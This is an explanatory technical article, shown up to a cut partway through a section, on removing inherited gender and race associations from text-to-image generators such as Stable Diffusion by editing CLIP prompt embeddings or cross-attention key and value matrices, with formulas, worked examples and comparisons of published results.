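# Editing text-encoder embeddings and cross-attention projections to remove inherited associations in image generators

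## How a prompt steers an image generator, and what it inherits

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a short written description, called the prompt. Such models learn from very large collections of captioned images, most of them from the web. A prompt always leaves much of the picture open. A prompt for roses may not name a colour, and a prompt for a doctor may not name a gender, but the picture has to show one. The model fills in the missing detail with what usually accompanied those words in its training data, so the roses come out red and the doctor usually comes out male. An *inherited association* is a link between concepts that a model learned from its training data and applies when the prompt does not ask for it.

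Retraining a generator to change such links is expensive, so researchers have looked for corrections they can apply after training. Two of these change how the model processes the prompt. One changes the *prompt embedding*, the list of vectors that represents the prompt inside the model, before it reaches the part that makes the image. The other leaves the embedding alone and replaces the values in the matrices through which it enters that part with new ones computed directly from a formula. This section uses Stable Diffusion to explain where each correction applies, because most researchers in this area run their experiments on this family of openly released models.

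### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a start token and an end token. It then produces one vector for each token, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes. That sequence of vectors is the prompt embedding.

The text encoder comes pretrained from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP pairs a text encoder with an image encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training them to predict whether an image and a piece of text belong together, using 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A phrase's vector therefore depends partly on the images that accompanied it in training. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept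 Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026) found that the embedding of "nurse" was closer to that of "female nurse" than to that of "male nurse", so the association was present before any image was generated.

The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for a token also depends on its neighbours. In "a pack of blue roses", the vector for "roses" includes some information about the colour. Some of the edits rely on this.

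### From noise to picture

The denoiser is the network that makes the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced its design. To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and the autoencoder translates between latents and pixels. The denoiser is trained on latents of real images with random noise added. It learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's embedding. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, subtracts some of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the final latent into pixels.

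Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser instead learned to use the output of CLIP's pretrained, frozen text encoder, including any associations already in that output.

Each image normally starts from new random noise, which accounts for much of the variety between pictures from the same prompt. With "a photo of a doctor", one sample of noise may produce a man at a desk and another a woman in a corridor. An inherited association therefore shows up only in how often a feature appears across many images. Researchers can also reuse the same noise before and after an edit, so that any difference between the two pictures comes from the edit alone.

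### Cross-attention

Text and image meet in the denoiser's cross-attention layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16. Each layer contains three learned matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the features at each position of the unfinished image into a query vector. The key matrix W_K turns each token's vector c into a key, W_K c, and the value matrix W_V turns the same vector into a value, W_V c. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer's output is

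softmax(QK^T/√m)V,

where m is the length of a key vector.

The product QK^T contains one score for every pair of image position and token, and the score is high when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by √m keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then exponentiates the scores at each position and rescales them to sum to 1. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the tokens' values. A word's key therefore determines where in the image it has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there. Suppose a position has scaled scores of 1 for "photo", 0 for "of" and 3 for "CEO", ignoring the other tokens. The weights are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, so the position receives mostly the value vector of "CEO".

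Only the queries depend on the image. The key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, do not change after training, and the prompt embedding c comes from the text encoder, so a given prompt has the same keys and values at every step and for every starting noise. In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) gave this as their reason for editing these two matrices in TIME, the first closed-form edit of this kind.

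In the cross-attention layers, the prompt contributes only through products of a matrix and a text vector, so a correction can change either factor. If a matrix P multiplies every token's vector c, then W_K(Pc) = (W_K P)c for the key matrix W_K, and the same holds for the value matrix W_V. A linear change to the embedding is therefore equivalent to multiplying the key and value matrices in every layer by the same P. Editing the matrices directly allows more, since each layer can have its own correction, and keys can have a different one from values. Neither option changes the query matrices or the rest of the denoiser, and how much of the skew comes from those parts is disputed.

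One further operation, classifier-free guidance, stands between these layers and the finished picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions. In the version for text, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) sets out, an empty prompt takes the place of the missing condition, and the step uses

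ε(empty) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty)),

where ε is the predicted noise and s, the guidance scale, is at least 1. A larger s gives images that fit the prompt better and vary less. If the embedding of "CEO" leans towards men, that lean is part of the difference in the brackets, and guidance multiplies it along with everything else. Guidance also separates the two kinds of edit a little. New key and value matrices process the empty prompt too and can shift both predictions, whereas a change to the prompt's embedding shifts only the first, unless someone applies it to the empty prompt as well.

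Later generators depart from this design to varying degrees. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder and has a denoiser three times as large, but it keeps cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both from 2024, pass text and image vectors through shared attention layers in which each alters the other, so the text-side keys and values no longer depend on the text alone. The argument for editing the key and value matrices specifically assumes the older design, and most of the evidence about the effects of such edits comes from that design.

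### Inherited associations in the output

Orgad and colleagues found that only 4% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for the prompt "A photo of a CEO" showed female figures. The same unedited model also skewed other professions toward one gender. Farmers were female in 2.4% of images and lawyers in 28.8%, while teachers were female in 84.8% and housekeepers in 99.2%.

Other tests have produced similar figures for CEOs. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), which extends the closed-form approach to many concepts at once, reports 6%. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) reports 3%, based on 1,000 images per profession generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Prompts without job titles can also skew toward men. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" produced men in 50 of 100 images, while "successful person" produced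 them in 88.

These models are old now, but SANA, a more recent generator, also shows a strong gender skew. Gaintseva and colleagues tested eight professions known for their skew and found that the average distance from an even gender split was 40 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 38 in SDXL and 47 in SANA, out of a possible 50. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models released between August 2022 and December 2024 were becoming less biased, but it measured things like unrequested objects in pictures of everyday items, not gender.

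The training data explain the direction of such skews better than their size. Mansi and colleagues trace the associations to LAION, the web-scraped dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and say that training amplifies them. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which about 10% of the people generated for "engineer" were women, although women made up 25% of the matching training examples. Gandikota and colleagues note that amplification is hard to measure, but the skew in the output can clearly differ from the skew in the data.

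All of this concerns *neutral prompts*, which leave the attribute open. An *explicit prompt*, such as "a photo of a male doctor", states the attribute, and the model should follow it. For gender, Gaintseva and colleagues therefore aim for each gender in half of the images for a neutral prompt, and the stated gender in all of the images for an explicit one. Pooling the results into a single score would hide a conflict between these two targets. An edit that made the generator ignore gender in the prompt and left the outcome to the starting noise might score perfectly on "a doctor" but still produce a man half the time for "a female doctor".

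When Gaintseva and colleagues tested the steps of their method separately, the version that looked better on neutral prompts was worse at following prompts that asked for a man. Pushing the cross-attention output towards a randomly chosen gender left images from neutral prompts 0.165 away from an even gender split on average. Also erasing the gender signal already present reduced that distance to 0.095, but it lowered the score on prompts that asked for a man from 0.379 to 0.230, on a scale where 0.5 means that every image showed a man.

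### The parity gap and its three scales

Researchers measure balance by generating many images per prompt, sorting them by attribute, and calculating how far the resulting share is from its target. This distance is called the *parity gap*. CLIP usually does the sorting. Given an image and two texts such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", it picks the text that fits the image better. This is convenient, but it means that the classifier comes from the same family of models as the generator's text encoder. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, checked their counts with human annotators. For the same 20 professions and the same unedited model, the gender gap was 0.472 using people's labels and 0.412 using CLIP's, measured on separate batches of images. That difference is acceptable when measuring large effects but too big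 when measuring small ones.

The scales cause more confusion than the sorting does. Let p be the share of images that show women, with a target of one half, and let d = |p − ½|.

- Orgad and colleagues divide the distance from 50% by 50%, which gives 2d. Gandikota and colleagues divide the distance from the desired share by the desired share, which for an even split is again 2d.
- Gaintseva and colleagues, like several others in recent years, report d itself.
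- Chuang and colleagues take the L2 distance between the observed shares and equal shares, that is, the square root of the summed squared differences. The share of women and the share of men each miss by d, so the result is √(d² + d²) = √2·d.

For the CEO prompt with 4% women, d is 0.46, and the three scales give quite different impressions of the same images:

| Scale | Source | Largest possible value | Value at 4% female |
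|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | Orgad and colleagues; Gandikota and colleagues | 1 | 0.92 |
| d | Gaintseva and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| √2·d | Chuang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Averages over professions convert by the same factors. Chuang and colleagues report a CLIP figure of 0.412 for unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1, which becomes 0.29 when divided by √2. Gaintseva and colleagues report 0.403 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5. Although the reported figures are almost identical, the first set of professions was 29 points from an even split on average and the second was 40.

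The factors hold only for attributes with two values. If there are five racial categories and every image shows the same one, the plain distance for that category is 0.8 and the L2 distance is 0.89, a ratio of about 1.1 rather than √2. The factors also don't apply to the Fairness Discrepancy that Mansi and colleagues report, a different scale on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at 0.564 for gender.

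All three scales ignore direction, so if an edit moves a profession from 4% women to 96%, its score does not change. In practice, the scales also do not reach zero. As a comparison, Orgad and colleagues added "male" or "female" to each prompt at random, and this still scored 0.142 on the 2d scale. With about 120 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would average roughly 0.07 by chance, so small differences between methods deserve little weight at that sample size.

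### An equal split is a choice

The methods can target ratios other than one half. Gandikota and colleagues let the user enter any desired ratio, and Gaintseva and colleagues define their task for any target distribution before choosing the uniform one. The main alternative to equal shares is proportional representation, in which the images match outside statistics such as the makeup of a country's workforce. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the actual US figures, so the unedited models fail by that standard too.

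The choice of target affects how an edit is judged. If 10% of the engineers a model generates are women, the result is 40 points from an even split but 15 from a target of 25%. An equal target is practical because it needs no statistics, so it suits prompts like "successful person" that have no census category. A proportional target requires choosing a country and a year, and it builds the present imbalance into the goal. Smith and colleagues complain, with some justice, that researchers leave precise targets such as an even gender split "largely undefended", though they do not settle which target to use. They add that a model can reach an even split and still serve one group worse, for instance with poorer images.

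The categories are also simplifications, as the researchers who use them admit. Orgad and colleagues call their perspective narrow because it covers only two genders and may exclude non-binary people. They also saw a risk that an edit giving non-binary people a fixed look would introduce another stereotype. Chuang and colleagues describe gender and race as complex social constructs, and say they used binary gender and five discrete racial groups mainly because existing benchmarks do. Gandikota and colleagues considered both CLIP and people so unreliable at sorting faces by race that they published example images for race but no numerical results.

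## The case for correcting the prompt embedding

The denoiser receives a prompt only through its embedding, and the skew is already visible there. This is why researchers who correct the embedding intervene before image generation starts. The correction takes little computation, often a single matrix multiplication, and it applies to any prompt, including ones nobody considered when computing the matrix. It also leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Chuang and colleagues, whose method later papers also call Debias-VL, propose one matrix as a standard step between the text encoder and the generator. They compute it from prompts alone, without images, labels or training. They contrast it with look-up tables of corrections for particular professions, which don't help with professions missing from the table.

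### How much of the skew the embedding contains

A prompt's embedding predicts much, but not all, of the gender skew in the generated images. Wang and Specia (2024), in *MoESD*, embedded the prompt "The photo of the face of a [occupation]" for the eight occupations that Stable Diffusion skews most towards men and the eight it skews most towards women. In two-dimensional plots, a clear boundary separated the two sets, both with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and with that of version 2.1. They made the plots with t-SNE, which can exaggerate gaps between clusters. In a more informative test, they checked whether the prompt's embedding was closer to its "male" or "female" version for 153 occupations. The result matched the direction of the skew in generated images for 72% of them. A refined version of the test reached 79%, but they tuned it on the same image counts, and it still got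 doctor, lawyer and firefighter wrong.

*Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP Based Image Editing* (Tanjim and colleagues, 2024) reports the same lean towards women for "nurse" that Mansi and colleagues found, and a lean towards men for "doctor". Such associations also extend beyond people. Chuang and colleagues found that the embedding for a land bird had a similarity of 0.75 to land backgrounds and 0.66 to water backgrounds, while the embedding for a water bird had a similarity of 0.65 to land and 0.70 to water.

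### Projecting out the attribute

Chuang and colleagues began with an operation that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used in 2016 to remove gender from word embeddings. They wrote prompts describing the unwanted attribute, such as "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a woman", and made the embeddings of these prompts the columns of a matrix A. The projection matrix is

P0 = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an embedding z by P0 removes the part of z that some combination of the columns of A can reproduce, and keeps the rest. If A has a single column a of length 1, the operation subtracts (a·z)a from z. This is called *projecting out* the direction a.

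The result depends on how well the prompts in A describe the attribute. A word like "man" has associations besides gender, and a few phrases such as "forest" or "beach" cover only some of the backgrounds a photo can have. These errors skew the directions in A, so P0 removes some content it should keep and leaves some of the attribute in place.

Even accurate prompts cause a problem because they share content. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* that "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" both contain "doctor", so projecting out both embeddings also removes some of the information about the profession. Prompts without a job title reduce the damage, but they still share "a photo of a person".

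A single direction is also not enough to describe an attribute like gender. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise gender from CLIP embeddings of face photographs, with 94.7% accuracy. Projecting out the most predictive direction lowered accuracy only to 92.9%. Removing five directions lowered it to 67.7%, and removing ten lowered it to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. These were image embeddings, but CLIP places images and text in the same space.

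### Calibrating with pairs of prompts

To get a better estimate, Chuang and colleagues added pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Once gender is gone, the two embeddings in a pair should be nearly the same. Let S be the set of pairs and |S| their number. The calibrated matrix P minimises

‖P − P0‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²,

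where the sum covers all pairs (i, j) in S. The first term keeps P close to the original projection. The second penalises any distance that remains between the two members of a pair, and λ sets how much that distance counts. Because the loss is quadratic in P, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

P* = P0 (I + λ′ Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹, with λ′ = λ/|S|.

The inverse on the right is the *calibration matrix*. A singular value decomposition makes its effect easier to see. If the differences z_i − z_j are the columns of a matrix, the decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, which is large when many pairs differ strongly along that direction. The calibration matrix multiplies the part of an embedding along each direction by

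1/(1 + λ′σ²).

Directions in which the pairs never differ have σ = 0 and stay unchanged, while those in which they differ a lot shrink towards zero without reaching it.

Chuang and colleagues also derive the calibration matrix from a second loss, which concerns a single prompt. Starting from the prompt's original embedding z₀, they look for the vector z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + λ′ Σ (zᵀz_i − zᵀz_j)².

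The solution stays near z₀ and is about equally similar to both prompts in each pair, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". It equals the calibration matrix times z₀, so shrinking the directions in which the pairs differ is the same operation as equalising the similarities.

A small example shows the difference between projection and calibration. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, the first for gender (positive means male) and the second for everything else. The embedding of "a doctor" is (0.6, 0.8), and the attribute prompts give the direction (0.96, 0.28), which is about 16 degrees off the true gender axis. Projecting out this direction changes "a doctor" to (−0.17, 0.58). The male lean has become a slight female lean, and the second coordinate has lost 28% of its value.

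For the calibration, let "male doctor" minus "female doctor" be (1, 0.2), and "male engineer" minus "female engineer" be (1, −0.2). Both differences are a little off the gender axis, but their errors point in opposite directions and cancel in the sum. σ² is 2 for gender and 0.08 for the rest. With λ′ = 2, the gender coordinate is multiplied by 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the other by 1/(1 + 0.16) = 0.86, so the calibration matrix alone turns "a doctor" into (0.12, 0.69). Its dot product with "male doctor" was 0.76 higher than with "female doctor" before the edit, and is 0.26 higher after it.

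### Tests on classifiers

Chuang and colleagues first tested the method on image classification, where CLIP assigns each image to the class whose text embedding is most similar. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background is misleading in some images. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the misleading cue. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds photographed on land.

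| Dataset and CLIP encoder | Unedited | P0 only | P0 with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |

Projection alone made the CelebA results worse with both encoders, while calibration improved all four results. One of the two 61.4% entries may be a copying error, since the average accuracies printed with them are also identical. The calibrated edit lowered average accuracy by at most 1.4 points and raised it on both datasets with ResNet-50. Methods that train on labelled images can still do better for the worst group, and the best reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14.

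When the pairs named only the attribute and left out the class name, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA, where it was well below the unedited model's accuracy. The value of λ mattered less in these tests, as raising it from 200 to 1,000 added only one or two points.

The edit also made image search results more balanced. Chuang and colleagues ran ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and measured how far the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 results exceeded an equal share, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no excess. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, the gender score fell from 0.206 to 0.102, which means the more common gender's share fell from about 61% to 55%. With the larger ViT-L/14, the gender score barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.200, but the race score fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

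### From classifiers to images

For image generation, Chuang and colleagues drop P0 and use only the calibration matrix. Here they aim to balance the groups rather than remove all information about them, because a classifier can ignore gender but a picture of a doctor has to show a person. *BioPro* (2025), a later method for several kinds of vision-language model, makes a similar distinction between captions and images. Projecting out gender makes neutral captions such as "a person" more likely, but an image usually has to show a gender, and one gender can remain more likely than the other after projection. *BioPro* therefore uses two matrices for images, one that moves female embeddings towards male ones and one that does the reverse.

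Dropping P0 leaves less gender information than the stated goal suggests. Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 100 job titles, used 80 to compute the matrix and held out 20 for testing. They set λ to 500, so λ′ for gender is 500/80 = 6.25. The male and female versions of the 80 training prompts started 0.56 apart on average. If those differences all pointed the same way, σ² would be about 80 × 0.56² = 25, and the matrix would divide the gender component by nearly 160. But the pairs ended up 0.14 apart, a quarter of the original distance. Any gender direction that most professions share must therefore have almost disappeared, and most of what remains is specific to particular professions. Leaving out P0 probably helps mainly by preserving the other content P0 would have removed.

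The matrix transferred well to new professions. For the 20 held-out job titles, the gap between male and female versions shrank from 0.54 to 0.16, almost as much as for the training titles. For race (White, Asian, Black, Indian and Latino), the gap shrank from 0.69 to 0.26.

Chuang and colleagues then generated 100 images per profession with Stable Diffusion 2.1, with and without the edit, using the same starting noise for both. CLIP sorted the images, and human annotators labelled 25 per held-out profession. The table shows the gender parity gap on the √2·d scale and the race parity gap as the corresponding L2 distance.

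| Attribute | Professions | Labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80 training | CLIP | 0.472 | 0.395 |
| Gender | 20 held-out | CLIP | 0.412 | 0.354 |
| Gender | 20 held-out | Human | 0.472 | 0.372 |
| Race | 80 training | CLIP | 0.485 | 0.434 |
| Race | 20 held-out | CLIP | 0.528 | 0.455 |
| Race | 20 held-out | Human | 0.723 | 0.589 |

All six figures improved, and the gain on unseen professions supports the idea of one general matrix, though the gain is modest. The gender split for these held-out professions went from 29 percentage points away from even to 25 by CLIP's count, and from 33 to 26 by the annotators' count. CLIP's labels differ from people's by as much as this change, and for race they differ by more, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

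The distance between male and female prompts fell by 70%, but the gender gap in the images fell by only 14% or 21%. If the skew came mainly from the embedding, these reductions would probably be closer. Some skew may survive in parts of the embedding that the pairs do not capture, or the denoiser may add more.

Stable Diffusion produced no women for "carpenter" or "builder" with or without the edit. Racial diversity hardly improved for "mathematician", which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the word's strong ties to historical figures. Poor generalisation to new words can't explain this failure, because "mathematician" was one of the training professions. The method did work for a non-social association. With pairs that placed 100 animals against land and water backgrounds, the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" produced both backgrounds instead of only water.

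The published formulas treat the prompt embedding as one vector z, but Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives one vector per token, and the paper does not specify how to apply the matrix to the sequence. Applying it is equivalent to changing the key and value matrices only if it multiplies every token's vector.

When Wang and Specia increased λ in the edit while keeping the starting noise fixed, the faces became steadily more masculine, and some switched from female to male. Their explanation is that an embedding can be equally similar to the male and female versions of a prompt without being neutral. Many vectors satisfy that condition, and the loss does not ensure that the denoiser will generate men and women equally often from the chosen one.

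### Can one matrix suit every prompt?

In *BendVLM* (2024), Gerych, Zhang and colleagues object to using the same linear correction for all prompts. They argue that the change that removes gender from "nurse" probably differs from the one that removes it from "handyman". The direction from "a female nurse" to "a male nurse" may also differ from the direction from "a baby girl" to "a baby boy".

Gerych and colleagues' alternative computes a new correction for each prompt. First, a language model writes versions of the prompt that state the attribute, and the method projects the differences between these versions and the original out of the prompt's embedding. This makes the embedding neutral with respect to those text directions, but the researchers show that it can still be closer to images of one group. The second step searches a collection of labelled photographs for the 100 images from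 each group that best match the prompt, then moves the embedding by the smallest amount that makes its average similarity to each group's images equal. For two groups, this step has a closed-form solution.

The image search test used negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". The scores below are for the ViT-B/16 encoder and show, again on a logarithmic scale, how over-represented one gender was compared with its share of the dataset.

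| Dataset | Unedited | P0 only | P0 with calibration | BendVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.447 | 0.097 |
| FairFace | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| CelebA | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 0.139 |

The fixed matrices increased skew on two of the three datasets. The calibrated matrix did better with ViT-L/14, the larger encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. It cut the gender score from 0.300 to 0.166 on FairFace and from 0.702 to 0.223 on CelebA. On UTKFace, the gender score stayed at 0.166, but racial skew rose. *BendVLM* had the lowest score in all of these comparisons.

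These results show that a fixed matrix can backfire, at least in search. They are weaker evidence about image generation, which Gerych and colleagues did not test. Chuang and colleagues' test on held-out professions partly counters the objection, since a matrix computed from 80 jobs brought the male and female prompts for 20 other jobs almost as close together as those for the original 80. However, that test used only job titles in one sentence pattern, so it does not cover cases like the baby girl and baby boy. Even the training pairs remained some distance apart, which suggests that the difference between "male" and "female" varies partly with the noun, as Gerych and colleagues suppose.

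Correcting each prompt separately also requires more resources. *BendVLM* needs a language model at the time of use and a set of photographs labeled by gender or race, both of which the embedding approach was supposed to avoid. Lian and colleagues do without the photographs. They have a language model write several male and female versions of each prompt, average each set, and use the difference between the averages as the direction to correct. Content common to both sets, such as "doctor", largely cancels out. They deliberately keep part of the gender component, so that the share that remains equals the edit's distortion as a share of the distortion a full projection would cause. For the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, this gives (0.24, 0.97), where both shares are 40%.

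Explicit prompts, which state an attribute such as gender, are a more basic problem for a matrix applied to every prompt. The calibration deliberately brings "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" together, so it also weakens the difference between them when a user asks for one or the other. Chuang and colleagues did not test such prompts, and Lian and colleagues later found that their edits made Stable Diffusion 2.1 produce the wrong gender more often. Gerych and colleagues suggest detecting prompts that state the attribute and leaving them unedited, which would work equally well with a fixed matrix.

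### FairImagen: removing group information and adding some back

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, keep the single matrix but compute it differently and add random variation afterwards. They start from a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and average the token vectors of each prompt into one pooled vector. Then they apply FairPCA, a version of principal component analysis. The ordinary method finds the directions along which data vary most, so that a smaller number of coordinates can represent the data with little loss. FairPCA also penalises directions that separate the groups. It chooses a matrix P with perpendicular columns of length 1 that minimises

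−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the pooled vectors and B contains one row per group, representing the direction of that group's embeddings. The first term rewards keeping variation, and the second punishes keeping group information. Multiplying by PPᵀ then edits both the pooled vector and every token's vector of a new prompt. Keeping fewer directions made the images more balanced but less faithful to the prompt.

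On its own, this step tended to produce people who looked oddly neutral, such as a firefighter without facial hair. Fu and colleagues therefore add noise to the pooled vector. For each group, they compute the direction from the overall average to the group's average and record how far the group's real prompts lie along it. For each new image, they draw one of these values and move the vector along that direction by that amount, scaled by an adjustable factor.

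Much of the improvement comes from the noise. Fu and colleagues score balance from 0, when all images show one group, to 1, when the groups are equal. When they compared different kinds of noise, the version based on recorded values scored 0.455 for gender, while random noise without any group direction scored 0.167. The original embedding without the projection scored 0.136. The successful version thus removes systematic group information and then puts some back at random, which is close to choosing a gender for each image.

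To handle gender and race together, Fu and colleagues treat every combination, such as "Asian female", as its own group and compute a single matrix. In a separate comparison, the single matrix gave a gender score of 0.429 and a race score of 0.325. Correcting one attribute after the other gave 0.106 and 0.345, losing nearly all of the gender correction. They attribute this loss to repeated projections that each remove more of the embedding.

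For its main test, *FairImagen* tuned the methods on 20 professions and generated 12 images for each of 100 others, using a Stable Diffusion 3 pipeline. The table compares *FairImagen* with two of the other embedding edits it tested and with FairPrompt, which writes the desired group into the prompt for each image. SDID adds or subtracts a single gender direction, and CDA swaps gendered words in the sample prompts.

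| Method | Gender alone | Race alone | Gender, both corrected | Race, both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| SDID | 0.507 | 0.370 | 0.223 | 0.256 |
| CDA | 0.547 | 0.358 | 0.362 | 0.270 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.537 | 0.320 |
| FairPrompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.690 | 0.478 |

For gender, this score equals 1 − 2d, so *FairImagen* reduced the average distance from an even split from 42 percentage points to 22. That is a much larger change than Chuang and colleagues achieved, although the two studies used different generators, professions and classifiers. *FairImagen* has a clear lead over CDA only when both attributes are corrected at once; for gender alone, the lead is smaller than the variation between random seeds. On average, image quality and the match between image and prompt both fell slightly. The match score dropped from 0.785 to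 0.771 for gender alone and to 0.753 for both attributes. Backgrounds and styles also became less consistent when the method corrected both.

An advantage of editing the embedding is that the change carries over directly to Stable Diffusion 3, unlike an edit designed for the key and value matrices of earlier versions. Replacing the text encoder with OpenCLIP or T5 also made little difference to the gender results.

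FairPrompt weakens that case, because it needs no access to embeddings and gave better balance in all four columns. Fu and colleagues regard it as an upper bound because it needs a suitable prompt for every image, which they consider too laborious for general use. They also argue that it overcorrects. For "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France", FairPrompt added some women, while *FairImagen* continued to show mostly men. They present *FairImagen*'s results as respect for the meaning of the prompt, but these look much like the result for "carpenter" in Chuang and colleagues' test, where a strong association survived the edit and counted as a failure. Neither *FairImagen* nor Chuang and colleagues' method can tell a legitimate association from a stereotype, and both have more trouble with strong associations than with weak ones.

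An experiment with firefighters also shows how hard it is to find the neutral point. Fu and colleagues moved the edited embedding step by step from the male direction to the female one and counted the men and women in the images. The switch from men to women came only after they had pushed the embedding past zero, where there is no added gender component, towards female. They attribute this to the prompts they used to compute the matrix, most of which were male examples, but a denoiser that generates men by default would produce the same result.

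## Rewriting one association in the cross-attention weights: TIME

The matrices that Chuang and colleagues and *FairImagen* compute change every prompt that passes through them. TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), by Orgad and colleagues, instead corrects one association at a time. It rewrites the key and value matrices inside the denoiser so that a word such as "CEO" has a different default from then on.

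Orgad and colleagues chose to edit the cross-attention key and value matrices because this is where text acquires visual meaning. A prompt's keys and values are the same at every step and for every starting noise, so one change covers every image. The company that runs a generator can make the edit once, and its users don't have to change their prompts. Orgad and colleagues want to use the method for stereotypes, outdated facts and fictional settings, such as a game in which roses are blue. The edit needs two short texts and no images. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the matrices make up 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters, and computing new ones takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

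### From two prompts to a new matrix

TIME starts with a source prompt that does not specify the attribute, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that does, such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder turns each prompt into a sequence of vectors. TIME pairs each source token's vector c_i with the vector c_i* of the same token in the destination prompt. It discards the vector for "blue", which has no counterpart in the source prompt. The colour still has an effect because the encoder mixes some information about it into the destination prompt's vector for "roses".

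Word order matters for this step because each token in CLIP's text encoder can draw only on the tokens before it, as Arad, Orgad and Belinkov explain in *ReFACT* (2023). "Roses" comes after "blue", so its vector reflects the colour, while "a", "pack" and "of" have the same vectors in both prompts. If the attribute came after the noun, the noun's vector would not change.

The new value for each source token should be the one its counterpart has now, v_i* = Wc_i*, where W is the existing value matrix. TIME looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

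Σ ‖W′c_i − v_i*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖².

The first term measures how far the source tokens still are from their targets. The second adds up the squared changes to all entries of the matrix, and λ sets how much they count. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ (W′c_i − v_i*)c_iᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0,

and collecting the terms that contain W′ gives the solution:

W′ = (λW + Σ v_i*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ c_i c_iᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists for any positive λ, so the best matrix is unique, although the calculation becomes numerically unstable for λ below 0.01. The key matrix has the same solution with keys in place of values, and TIME solves for each of the 16 layers separately. Tokens like "a" and "pack", whose vectors are the same in both prompts, already have their target values, so their terms in the sum penalize changes to the matrix that would alter those values.

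### What the edit does to other words

The formula is easier to understand for a single token with vector c and target v*. In that case, the new matrix sends any vector x to

W′x = Wx + (v* − Wc)(cᵀx)/(λ + |c|²).

The difference v* − Wc is the full shift from the word's old value to the destination's. The rest of the added term is the fraction of that shift applied to x, which depends on the inner product of x and the edited word's vector c. The table shows this fraction for the edited word and for a neighbour whose inner product with c is 0.8, assuming |c| = 1.

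| λ | Edited word | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% |

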